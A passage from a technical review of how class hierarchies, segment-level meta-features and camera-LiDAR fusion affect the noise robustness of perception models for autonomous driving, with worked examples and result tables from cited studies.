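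Suppose a noisy detection gets scores of 0.38 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.32 for "post". With a threshold of 0.4, no class passes, so a flat classifier discards the detection. But the pedestrian and cyclist scores add up to 0.68, so a hierarchical classifier that can fall back to the broader class "person" can still report a person.

Falling back to a coarser class addresses the kind of failure seen in Tempe, where the software discarded the woman's past positions each time it changed her class. The tracker could have kept those positions if it had used a stable coarse class such as "moving object".

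Coarse classes need their own thresholds, because adding up the scores of their subclasses also raises the scores of false detections. At the top of the tree the sum is always 1, so a system that used the same threshold at every level would detect "something" at every location.

*Hierarchical Insights* (Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker, 2024) tests falling back to broader classes on LiDAR data from driving. Its model assigns each point a class from a tree with four levels: the original classes, broader groups, "static" or "dynamic", and "any". Training gives some weight to the correct class at every level, and the most to the original class. The model then outputs the most probable class across all levels. In one recording, it labelled a child with a scooter "dynamic", while a model trained without the tree labelled the child "vegetation".

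The benefit depends on how much a correct coarse answer is worth. Dreissig and colleagues use the overlap measure mIoU, with partial credit $a$ for a correct answer one level up, $a^2$ for two levels and $a^3$ for three. They also gave the ordinary model a simple fallback rule, which moves an answer up the tree when its confidence is low:

| Credit $a$ | Ordinary model with fallback rule | Tree model |
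|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 53.4% |
| 0.3 | 55.9% | 57.2% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 68.7% |

When coarse answers earn no credit, the tree model scores slightly worse than the flat one, because it gives up some exact answers that would have been right. It scores much better when coarse answers earn full credit, but this is partly because the answer "any" is always correct and earns as much as "pedestrian", although it gives the planner almost no information.

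If the tree model must always name an exact class, it scores 58.0%, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary model. Its confidence is also more trustworthy on clean data, where the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) falls from 17.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

Dreissig and colleagues then tested the same models on recordings from snow, fog and rain without retraining them:

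| Model | Exact mIoU, normal data | Exact mIoU, bad weather | Share kept | Calibration error, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5% | 19.4% | 35% | 34.1 |
| Tree | 58.0% | 22.8% | 39% | 36.1 |
| Flat, trained with random variation in its scores | 56.3% | 22.7% | 40% | 34.2 |

The tree model keeps a larger share of its score than the ordinary model, but so does a flat model that learns how uncertain its scores are. The calibration advantage disappears when a vehicle would need it most, and unreliable confidence makes the choice of when to fall back unreliable too. The recordings also come from a different dataset, so the test combines the effects of weather and unfamiliar surroundings. It does not isolate range error or missing points.

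Coarse labels can also help in training. A distant pedestrian with a dozen LiDAR points may be impossible to tell from a cyclist, and forcing annotators to choose creates label errors. In *LEVIRDet*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in a collection of satellite and aerial images with 2.56 million boxes. Annotators choose the most specific class that the image supports, using a broader one when the image is too coarse or degraded. If an object is labelled only "aircraft", the training loss does not penalise the detector for predicting a specific type of aircraft.

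At prediction time, Yang and colleagues' detector scores each class by the lowest score on its path through the tree. This prevents a high score for "pedestrian" when the score for "person" is low, but it can also amplify noise. Suppose the scores for "person" and "pedestrian" both average 0.5 and fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single score falls below a threshold of 0.4 in 15.9% of frames, while the lower of the two does so in 29.2%. The real increase would be smaller, because both scores come from the same network and tend to fluctuate together. They report strong detection results on nine other image collections, but their detector was trained on far more data and has several other new parts, so these results do not isolate the effect of the tree.

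### A controlled test for driving

A conclusive experiment would train detectors that differ only in how they use the tree. nuScenes would be a suitable dataset, with its ten classes grouped into vehicles, people and two-wheelers, and fixed objects. All versions should have the same sensors, network size, training data and training time:

| Version | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Flat, ordinary loss | the baseline |
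| Flat, with label smoothing | gains that need no tree |
| Flat, tree in the loss | the effect of the tree on training |
| Flat, random tree in the loss | whether the tree's meaning matters |
| Coarse-to-fine, hard decisions | the cost of early mistakes |
| Coarse-to-fine, multiplied probabilities | how much of that cost is avoidable |

A classifier can fall back to a coarse class without a separate network. Testers can add up each version's class probabilities within each coarse class and use the same rule to decide when any version stops there. They should choose the thresholds on separate data so that every version raises the same number of false alarms on clean recordings.

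Testers should calibrate the noise in electrons per pixel for cameras and in multiples of the specified range error for LiDAR. nuScenes supplies only processed images, so for the camera part testers would need to either use a driving dataset with RAW images or approximately reverse the camera's processing. They should make several independent noisy copies of each frame to count how often its predicted class changes. They should also train each version of the classifier several times, because many of the differences above are only one or two points.

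Testers should report exact and coarse AP separately at every noise level. The main result would be the difference between the two detectors' losses:

$$D = (\text{AP}_{\text{flat, clean}} - \text{AP}_{\text{flat, noisy}}) - (\text{AP}_{\text{tree, clean}} - \text{AP}_{\text{tree, noisy}})$$

If the flat detector falls from 60 to 45 and the tree detector from 63 to 48, $D$ is zero. The tree detector scores higher, but noise lowers both scores by 15 points. RCE would be 25% for the flat detector and 23.8% for the tree detector, which would look like a small gain in robustness purely because of the higher clean score. If the tree detector instead falls from 60 to 48, $D$ is 3 and the tree has reduced the loss from noise. The class structure itself deserves credit only if $D$ is also larger for the real tree than for the random one.

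For the coarse-to-fine versions, testers should record whether each error occurred at the root or at a leaf. If most of the additional errors occur at the root as noise increases, a different tree or a later decision might help. If they occur at the leaves, the system will often still classify a person correctly as a person, and falling back to the coarse label is the more promising remedy.

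## Whether meta-features reduce sensitivity to noise

Meta-features change the evidence a classifier uses, whereas a class tree changes how it chooses an answer from that evidence. For example, a meta-feature might replace the confidence at one pixel with the average over a whole pedestrian. Averages fluctuate less than single values, so a decision based on them might be steadier. Direct evidence for this is even scarcer than it is for class trees, partly because researchers use "meta-feature" to mean several different things.

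### Meanings of "meta-feature"

In research on choosing algorithms, a meta-feature describes a whole dataset. *Characterizing classification datasets* (Rivolli, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a function that turns a dataset into a fixed number of values that help predict how well algorithms will perform on it. These values include the number of classes, the average skewness of the columns, and the accuracy of a simple, fast algorithm. They might help an engineer choose a detector for night-time recordings, but they are the same for every pedestrian in the dataset, so they cannot make a single detection less sensitive to noise.

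In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) use "meta-features" to mean descriptions of single examples, from which they learn rules that predict a model's errors. Their experiment did not involve noise. One visual question-answering model was wrong 82.7% of the time when a "what" question asked about a letter. Sending questions that required reading to a specialised model raised overall accuracy only from 69.64% to 69.82%.

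The two meanings that matter for sensor noise are groups of features combined into fewer numbers, and quantities computed from a model's outputs.

### Why averaging can help

Suppose a classifier averages $n$ features. The noise in each has variance $v$, and the noise in every pair has correlation $c$. The variance of the sum has a part $nv$ from the single features and a part $n(n-1)cv$ from the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

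$$\text{Var} = \frac{nv + n(n-1)cv}{n^2} = \frac{v\,(1+(n-1)c)}{n}$$

The table shows the standard deviation that remains, as a percentage of that of one feature:

| Correlation $c$ | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging. At $c = 0.1$, the noise never falls below $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, of its original level, however many features the classifier averages. Neighbouring features in a network are usually correlated because the network computes them from overlapping parts of the image and the camera's processing spreads noise over neighbouring pixels.

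Averaging features can greatly reduce classification errors, but the benefit is smaller when their noise is correlated. Suppose each feature averages 0.2 for a pedestrian and −0.2 for a post, with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses one feature confuses the two in 42% of cases. With the mean of 100 features, the error rate is 2.3% if the noise is independent and 27% if the noise in each pair of features has a correlation of 0.1.

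A flat classifier can also average the 100 features by giving each the same weight, so a mean adds no new information. Any advantage of meta-features has to come from training. A network with built-in averages has fewer weights to fit and may rely less on the fine detail that noise obscures first. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested against a flat network that can learn the same averages.

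### What averaging does not remove

Averaging does not reduce bias, such as a constant error in a LiDAR's range measurements. It also does not reduce errors from any fault that affects all the features at once, such as a dirty lens or a drop in gain.

Noise can turn into bias inside a network. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 can raise the average of an edge feature from 0 to 0.4. If 100 such features are independent, their mean is still 0.40 but its standard deviation is only 0.06, so averaging makes the false edge signal more consistent.

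Averaging over a large area can also hide high uncertainty on a small object. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1% of an image, and the model's uncertainty is 0.9 on her and 0.05 everywhere else. The average over the image is 0.0585, the same as if uncertainty had risen slightly across the whole image.

In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared ways of condensing a map of pixel uncertainties into one number, using ten test scenarios from medicine, biology, farming and street scenes. The plain average was close to random guessing at recognising unfamiliar images in six of the ten, and it ranked among the worst methods for detecting failed segmentations. The best method for detecting failures averaged only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the predicted objects covered.

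The plain average did well on street scenes, where a network trained on video-game images had to process real photographs and uncertainty rose across much of the picture. Sensor noise also affects the whole picture, so the average may be a reasonable sign that a frame is noisy but a poor sign that the model has missed a pedestrian.

### MetaSeg: judging one segment at a time

MetaSeg avoids averaging over the whole image by computing its meta-features separately for each object-like region. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, designed it for networks that assign a class to every pixel. For each pixel, such a network outputs a probability $p_y$ for each of $q$ classes. MetaSeg condenses these into two measures of uncertainty, the entropy $E$ and the probability difference $D$:

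$$E = -\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y \qquad\qquad D = 1 - p_{\text{first}} + p_{\text{second}}$$

Here $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ are the two largest probabilities, so $D$ is 1 minus the margin. Both measures are 0 when the network is certain and 1 when all classes are equally likely. For three classes, they give:

| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Post | $E$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
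| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Next, MetaSeg groups touching pixels of the same predicted class into segments. It averages $E$ and $D$ over each segment, and separately over its interior and boundary, because networks are usually uncertain where one object meets another. It adds the segment's size and the ratio of its size to that of its boundary, since ragged segments are often wrong. This produces 15 numbers, which MetaSeg combines with the average class probabilities.

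A second model, a logistic regression, uses these values to predict whether the segment is false. A segment counts as false if it overlaps no real object of its class. This standard is lenient, because a single shared pixel makes a segment count as true.

Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg with two segmentation networks on 500 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German and other European cities. They report AUROC, the probability that the second model rates a randomly chosen false segment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would score 50%.

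| Segmentation network | False segments | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, all meta-features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65 (more accurate) | 25% | 77.94% | 87.71% |
| MobilenetV2 (faster) | 42% | 76.74% | 86.77% |

The paper's headline AUROC of up to 91.55% comes from brain scans, not from driving, and its results include a higher value of 91.93% for another network on the same scans.

Combining meta-features works better than using entropy alone. Much of the gain comes from the margin $D$, whose average had a correlation of −0.85 with segment quality, compared with −0.70 for average entropy. Even so, at its default threshold the second model missed 4,480 of the 11,331 false segments from the more accurate network.

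This test, too, is weak on small objects, because it left out segments without an interior. A pixel belongs to the interior only if all eight of its neighbours are in the segment, so the test excluded any pedestrian so distant that their segment is only two pixels wide.

A later design, *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (2024), also gives the second model information about neighbouring segments.

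### The LiDAR version

*False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (Colling, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to LiDAR. The extended method, LidarMetaSeg, arranges the points as an image with one row per beam, then computes more than 100 meta-features per segment, including the mean and variance of its points' distance, position and reflection strength. The second model is a set of decision trees.

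AUPRC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false segments. Random guessing would score about the share of segments that are false.

| Data and network | False segments | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, all meta-features | AUPRC, all meta-features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, RangeNet++ | 22% | 79.21% | 90.58% | 73.47% |
| SemanticKITTI, SalsaNext | 21% | 80.84% | 91.16% | 74.35% |
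| SemanticKITTI, Cylinder3D | 15% | 83.80% | 90.78% | 64.54% |
| nuScenes, Cylinder3D | 10% | 82.81% | 90.05% | 50.25% |

The value of 79.21% may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same number and the same spread for accuracy.

AUROC is nearly constant, but AUPRC falls as false segments become rarer, because a larger share of the segments flagged as false are then true. On nuScenes, the second model classified 91.00% of segments correctly, while calling every segment true would have been correct for 89.85%.

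Distance and reflection strength determine much of a LiDAR's noise, but leaving out these and all other meta-features measured directly from the point cloud lowered AUROC by at most one percentage point. The segmentation networks use the same measurements as input, so their probabilities may already capture most of this information.

Colling and colleagues excluded segments with fewer than ten points, which removed about 87% of the segments in SemanticKITTI but only 1% of the points. They found very similar results with other limits. Still, the ten-point limit would barely include a pedestrian who receives a dozen points at 60 metres, and would exclude one who receives four or five at 100 metres.

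### Detecting errors and resisting noise

Neither version of MetaSeg makes the first network less sensitive to noise. If noise causes that network to label a pedestrian as vegetation, the label stays wrong even when the second model marks the segment as suspicious. A vehicle could use the warning to slow down or to rely on another sensor.

MetaSeg also cannot examine an object that the first network has missed completely, because there is no segment from which to compute meta-features. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which applies similar averages to medical scans, counts such cases separately as undetectable failures. In driving, these failures include pedestrians whom the network has labelled as part of the road or a hedge.

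Neither MetaSeg paper adds noise to its test data, and noise could make the second model less accurate. Suppose that, on clean data, $D$ for real pedestrians is normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the second model rejects segments with $D$ above 0.6. It then rejects 2.3% of real pedestrians. If noise makes the first network less certain and raises the mean to 0.5, it rejects 15.9%. Noise could also make the first network confidently wrong, in which case $D$ stays low and the second model accepts false segments.

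The probabilities MetaSeg depends on become less reliable in difficult conditions, as Dreissig and colleagues found for LiDAR data recorded in bad weather. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests Cityscapes images with two levels of Gaussian noise and with other corruptions. Combining several networks improved the segmentation but did not reliably correct its confidence.

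*Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) is closer to a suitable test of the second model. It adds Gaussian noise to selected pixels of satellite images, varies the noise level in training and testing, and compares maps of uncertainty with maps of errors. A test like this can show whether uncertainty still indicates errors under noise, but not whether the first model makes fewer of them.

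### When the second model changes the output

Meta-features can reduce sensitivity to noise if the system uses them to decide which detections to keep. For a pedestrian whose confidence averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the share of frames in which the detector misses her from 15.9% to 2.3%. The lower threshold also lets in more false detections, which a second model must then use the meta-features to remove.

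Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *MetaFusion*, tested this idea on people in Cityscapes. Instead of a lower threshold, they divided each class's probability by how often that class occurs at that position in the training images. If a pixel has a probability of 0.1 for "human" and 0.9 for "road", and the two classes occur there 1% and 40% of the time, the results are 10 and 2.25, so the pixel becomes "human". A second model like MetaSeg's then checks the additional human segments and restores the original label where it judges them false. With the faster segmentation network, the results were:

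| Method | Missed people | False people |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 839 | 865 |
| Full frequency correction | 476 | 4,885 |
| Full correction, with second model | 553 | 1,606 |
| 95% correction, no second model | 571 | 1,988 |

The second model removes two thirds of the false people in the full correction's output, but this comparison exaggerates its value because a slightly weaker correction already removes most of them without any meta-features. Compared with that simpler method, the second model leaves 19% fewer false people and 3% fewer missed people. With the more accurate network, it reduces false people by 12% at almost the same number of missed people (532 against 530). These gains are real but modest, and they come from clean images.

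The most useful meta-feature was the share of neighbouring pixels labelled as a bicycle, which was much more useful than the uncertainty measures. A bicycle next to a detected rider is good evidence that the rider is real, but noise could weaken this evidence because the network also has to recognise the bicycle.

*False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) uses the same kind of filter on images that differ from the training data and relabels rejected segments as background.

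Night driving provides a test with real noise. *YOdar* (Kowol, Rottmann and colleagues, 2020) lowered the threshold of YOLOv3, a camera detector, to obtain more candidate boxes for vehicles. A second model then decided which boxes to keep, using nine numbers for each: two scores from the detector, the box's position, width, height and area, and the mean and spread of the vehicle probabilities that a separate radar network assigned to that part of the image.

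On 1,006 night frames from nuScenes, YOdar achieved an mAP of 39.40%, compared with 31.36% for the camera detector. Kowol and colleagues also lowered the camera detector's threshold until it found about as many vehicles as YOdar (1,478 against 1,467). At that threshold, the camera detector reported 1,024 false vehicles, compared with 449 for YOdar.

This comparison at equal detections is fairer than comparing scores at default thresholds, but YOdar also had radar data that the camera detector lacked. The radar network alone reached an mAP of only 7.93%, though it could still supply useful evidence about boxes that the camera had found. Testing the second model without the two radar numbers would show how much the other meta-features contribute. The night frames also combine photon noise with darkness and glare. Without the same comparison by day, it is unclear whether YOdar loses less performance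 at night or is better both day and night.

### Learned features when a sensor fails

The other relevant kind of meta-feature combines groups of features before the final decision. *Object Classification Based on Unsupervised Learned Multi-Modal Features For Overcoming Sensor Failures* (2019) learns joint features from images and point clouds without class labels. It then trains one classifier on the joint features and others on single-sensor features. A decision module chooses among the classifiers by measuring how close the current features are to those in the training data.

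The distance between the joint features and the training data is itself a meta-feature. If camera noise makes this distance large, the module can switch to the point-cloud classifier. Schneider and colleagues found that corruptions caused more errors when they moved feature statistics further from their clean values, which gives some support for treating distance as a warning sign. Switching does not help if noise affects both sensors, or if the noisy features resemble those of another class.

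The test used ModelNet40, a collection of computer-made shapes in 40 classes, such as chairs and aeroplanes. Accuracy was 14% higher on noisy point clouds and 6% higher on noisy images than with late fusion, which combines the outputs of separate classifiers.

This is the most direct evidence here, because the noise was added deliberately and the system's own classifications improved. But both systems use two sensors, so the comparison is between two ways of combining them. The improvement could come from the joint features or from the ability to ignore a bad sensor, and a flat classifier with that ability might improve as much. Isolated, computer-generated objects are also much easier to separate from their surroundings than a pedestrian beside a parked car.

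### Driving policies composed from earlier ones

*Composing Meta-Policies for Autonomous Driving Using Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liaw, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) has some relevance to this question because it combines existing driving-control models under sensing noise. In its simulation, a small car had to reach a target. One policy, a rule that selects an action from the car's current state, had learned to drive a car that slips, and another had learned to drive a car that pulls to one side. The new track contained areas with each fault, and a "meta-policy" learned which of the two policies to follow at each step.

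With exact observations, the meta-policy reached a reward of 87.90 after 100 rounds of training, while a policy trained from scratch needed 500 rounds to reach 89.16. The better of the two old policies scored 9.55 on its own. When Liaw and colleagues added noise to the observations, the meta-policy stopped improving after about 50 rounds, while the policy trained from scratch had not settled after 200.

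This shows that the meta-policy learned faster with noisy data, which is different from being robust to noise. The noise was present during training, and the main result is the number of training rounds. A robustness test would measure how much performance a trained policy loses when the noise increases. The comparison also favors the meta-policy, because its 50 rounds exclude the training of the two older policies, and it chose between two options while the new policy chose among nine actions.

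Memory may explain part of the result. Among policies trained from scratch, those that used past observations did better in strong noise, as expected if they average over time. But a meta-policy without memory learned faster than one with it, which surprised Liaw and colleagues. Both older policies in the noisy tests had memory, so the meta-policy may have benefited from it without needing its own.

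The observations consisted of two numbers for position, one for speed and one for direction. The study involved no camera, LiDAR or object classification, so it is only weak evidence about perception. It supports the narrower idea that reusing trained components can make learning easier when measurements are noisy.

### The missing comparison

Whether meta-features reduce sensitivity to noise is an open question, because no published study appears to compare a model using meta-features with a flat one at equal clean accuracy and under equal sensor noise. The studies of MetaSeg, LidarMetaSeg and MetaFusion added no noise, YOdar had an additional sensor, and the test of learned features compared two fusion methods.

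A test of whether meta-features reduce sensitivity to noise would compare two detectors with the same sensors and the same AP on clean data. If one scores higher, testers could make its network smaller until the scores match. One detector would pass its candidate boxes to a second model that uses meta-features. The other would have a second model of the same size that uses the original features, so that any difference could not come from having a second stage.

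As in the test of class trees, both detectors should start with the same number of false alarms on clean recordings. Testers should count false alarms again at each noise level, because a system can appear to miss fewer pedestrians simply by accepting more boxes.

Evaluations should also report results separately by object size. If the noise is independent, averaging over 1,000 pixels reduces its standard deviation to 3% of its original value, but averaging over a dozen LiDAR points reduces it only to 29%. Meta-features based on averages would therefore probably help most with large, nearby objects, which detectors already find most easily.

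## How combining sensors helps and fails

A pedestrian 60 metres away returns only about a dozen LiDAR points but can still cover more than a hundred camera pixels. The photon noise in those pixels is unrelated to the LiDAR's range error, so combining the two measurements averages out part of both errors. How well this works depends on how much weight the system gives each sensor. If it keeps relying on a sensor that has become noisy, it can perform worse than it would without that sensor.

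### Weighting two distance estimates

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the same car. Their estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are right on average, have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and have uncorrelated errors. A weighted average gives a share $a$ to the second sensor:

$$y = (1-a)\,x_1 + a\,x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(y) = (1-a)^2\sigma_1^2 + a^2\sigma_2^2$$

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, find the best share by setting the derivative of the variance to zero:

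$$-2(1-a)\,\sigma_1^2 + 2a\,\sigma_2^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

Each estimate therefore gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance, a rule known as inverse-variance weighting. The variance of the result follows from

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

so the combination is always more precise than either sensor alone. The errors need not be Gaussian, but the variances have to be right.

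If one sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and another has 1 metre, their weights are about 99% and 1%. The combined standard deviation is 0.0995 metres, half a millimetre less than that of the better sensor alone. Two sensors with standard deviations of 0.1 metres would give 0.071 metres, so fusion improves most on the better sensor when both are about equally good.

Now suppose the first sensor degrades to 2 metres:

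| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Old weights (99% and 1%) | 1.98 m |
| Second sensor alone | 1.00 m |
| Updated weights (20% and 80%) | 0.89 m |

With the old weights, the combined error is almost twice that of the second sensor alone, but updating the weights keeps even the degraded sensor slightly useful. The old weights become harmful once the first sensor's standard deviation exceeds 1.01 metres, just above the second sensor's. A fusion system therefore needs a current estimate of each sensor's noise.

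The Kalman filter in a tracker uses the same rule to weigh its prediction against each new detection, as *State Estimation* (2026) explains. The optimal weight on the detection is 0.25 if the detection has three times the variance of the prediction.

The rule does not protect against bias. If a LiDAR with 99% of the weight reads 0.5 metres short, the combined estimate is 0.495 metres short, but its calculated standard deviation is still 10 centimetres.

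### Where detectors combine camera and LiDAR

Most recent detectors combine learned features instead of finished distance estimates. Some, such as EPNet and MVX-Net, attach image features to each LiDAR point. Others use a shared bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground seen from above. BEVFusion places image features on this grid using estimated depths, adds the LiDAR features for the same cells, and passes both to another network.

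A third design, used in TransFusion and CMT, represents each candidate object as a list of numbers called an object query. The network repeatedly updates each query with camera and LiDAR features, then converts it to a bounding box and a class.

The older alternative, late fusion, runs two complete detectors and merges their bounding boxes. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, late fusion tolerates the failure of one sensor, but it is harder to train as a whole and may cost more to deploy.

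In the three designs that combine features, training determines how much each sensor contributes. If the training data is clean, the network learns a balance that suits clean sensors, much like the fixed weights of 99% and 1%. Attention and gates can change the balance for each input, but they respond reliably only to differences that mattered in training.

Noise is also hard to recognise at this stage. Thai and colleagues point out that a degraded image still produces features of the expected shape. In BEVFusion, each grid cell holds 80 camera features and 256 LiDAR features, however noisy the sensors are. Unlike a distance estimate in a Kalman filter, these features come without a variance, so the next stage gets no indication that they are unreliable.

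Combining sensors can give worse results than using one sensor. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, removed all LiDAR points from nuScenes recordings. The mAP of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, fell from 66.9 to 0.0, although all six cameras were working and a camera-only detector reached 32.6. In simulated snow at the fourth of five severity levels, BEVFusion scored 7.0 and CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, scored 11.9, even though BEVFusion leads by more than ten points on clean data.

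*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same problem in panoptic segmentation, which labels every point and separates individual objects. Leading methods lost 5 to 16 points when one sensor was corrupted. Under sensor failures, a method that estimates each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points, while a strong baseline lost about 5.

### Predicted variances in MambaFusion

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, bring inverse-variance weighting into a learned detector. For every cell of the bird's-eye view, their network predicts a variance for the camera features $Q_C$ and another for the LiDAR features $Q_L$. It also computes a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 from signs of reliability, such as the density of LiDAR points and the spread of the depth estimates. The fused feature is

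$$Q = \frac{g\,Q_C/\sigma_C^2 + (1-g)\,Q_L/\sigma_L^2}{g/\sigma_C^2 + (1-g)/\sigma_L^2}$$

For $g = 0.5$, a camera variance of 4, and a LiDAR variance of 1, the camera gets a weight of 20%, the same as the degraded sensor above.

The network estimates these variances itself, unlike the variances in that example. Training adjusts them to improve detection, with a small penalty that pulls both towards 1, so they may not change when the network meets an unfamiliar kind of noise. Range noise is particularly hard to detect because it moves LiDAR points without changing their number.

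On nuScenes-C, MambaFusion tolerates camera noise far better than LiDAR noise. Its clean mAP is 74.9:

| Noise type | mAP, noise in camera | mAP, noise in LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 74.6 | 62.5 |
| Uniform | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| Impulse | 73.8 | 70.0 |

The average loss is 0.7 points for camera noise and 7.7 points for LiDAR noise. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that LiDAR geometry can replace degraded image features better than images can replace degraded geometry. This is plausible for a detector that gets exact positions mainly from LiDAR, but it does not hold for every detector. The next table gives average losses over the same three noise types. The first five rows come from the results of Narayanan and colleagues, and the last from a test by Thai and colleagues at severity 2 only:

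| Detector | Clean mAP | Loss, camera noise | Loss, LiDAR noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| TransFusion | 66.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| RoboFusion-L | 69.9 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| FUTR3D | 64.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

BEVFusion loses about as much performance to camera noise as to LiDAR noise, but FUTR3D and MoME lose much more to camera noise. Which sensor can compensate for the other therefore depends on the detector. How much performance each detector loses also depends on the benchmark's severity levels, which have no common unit for cameras and LiDAR.

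MambaFusion leads RoboFusion-L by 5.0 points on clean data, 8.4 under camera noise and 4.5 under LiDAR noise. Its design may therefore help against camera noise, but its lead under LiDAR noise reflects a better detector in general. Removing the training term for the variances lowered the clean NDS from 77.9 to 77.2, which shows that the term is useful, but not that the predicted variances respond correctly to noise.

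### Leaving out a sensor during training

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which means randomly removing all the data from one sensor during training so that the detector has to learn to find objects with the other. MambaFusion uses sensor dropout with a probability of 15%. It keeps 85% of its clean mAP without camera images and 67% without LiDAR.

Dropout can substantially reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues added it to BEVFusion without other changes, mAP without LiDAR rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but clean mAP fell from 66.9 to 56.1. The mAP without cameras also fell, from 56.2 to 44.1, even though the training had included cases without cameras.

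Dropout probably does not reduce accuracy on clean data in general, since CMT was also trained with missing sensors and reaches a clean mAP of 70.3, with 38.3 when it has no LiDAR. BEVFusion's joint network more likely had too little training to adapt. In the same study, another version that used both sensors but skipped the first phase of training scored only 23.4 on clean data, far below CenterPoint with LiDAR alone.

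### Routing each object to an expert

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector that separates the sensors more strictly. Its three decoders, called experts, turn object queries into boxes. One expert uses only camera features, another only LiDAR features, and the third both. For each query, a small router picks one expert based on the features around the object's expected position. If the LiDAR covers only the road ahead, MoME can use both sensors for a car in front and the camera expert for a car behind. Each query passes through only one decoder, so MoME needs about as much computation as an ordinary detector.

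Park and colleagues first train the experts on complete data, then freeze them and train the router. In a third of cases they remove the LiDAR data and label the camera expert as correct, in another third they do the reverse, and in the rest they label the joint expert as correct. The router's training therefore includes no examples of a sensor that works but is noisy.

The results reflect this training. CMT is a suitable comparison because it also trained with missing sensors but has a single decoder. The MoME scores are from the test by Thai and colleagues:

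| Condition | CMT, mAP | MoME, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No LiDAR | 38.3 | 42.4 |
| LiDAR covers only 120° | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| No cameras | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| 4 of 32 LiDAR beams | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Dirt on camera lenses | 65.0 | 64.1 |

MoME gains most when the LiDAR provides no data, either everywhere or in one direction. It is no better than CMT when the LiDAR scan is thinned out or the camera lenses are dirty. *SARFusion* (2026) extends the idea by adding a scene-wide reliability estimate to the local evidence about each object.

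Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, combine the outputs of three experts instead of choosing one. They also split each sensor's features into a part that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and class, and a part that only one can. If noise damages the shared part in one sensor, the other sensor can still supply it.

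A detector based on BEVFusion was less sensitive to LiDAR noise than BEVFusion itself, even though it was trained only on clean data. Under heavy random position errors, its mAP fell by 7.6 points, compared with 10.9 for BEVFusion. It was no more robust to low light, which affects the cameras. There its mAP fell by 7.2 points, compared with 6.5 for BEVFusion.

### Training the camera path first

According to Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion's performance collapses without LiDAR because LiDAR gives such accurate positions during training that the network comes to depend on it and never develops a usable camera path. Their remedy, Grace-BEV, trains the camera path first.

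Zhang and colleagues use two paths to place image features on the bird's-eye grid, one guided by LiDAR depths and one that works without LiDAR. The path without LiDAR starts from a trained camera-only detector. Next, they freeze both paths and train a router, which sets the mix between them, and a gate, which adjusts the combined camera and LiDAR features in each cell. Finally, they train everything together at a very low learning rate. In the last two phases, they leave out the LiDAR in 25% of cases and the cameras in another 25%.

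With this change, three detectors that had scored 0.0 without LiDAR reached 32.8 to 34.7, and their clean mAP rose by 0.4 to 1.4 points. BEVFusion's computing time hardly changed. It now scores 32.8 without LiDAR, almost the same as the camera-only detector's 32.6, so the fallback works about as well as one could expect.

The benefit depends on practising each failure:

| Left out in training | Clean mAP | mAP without LiDAR | mAP without cameras |
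|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
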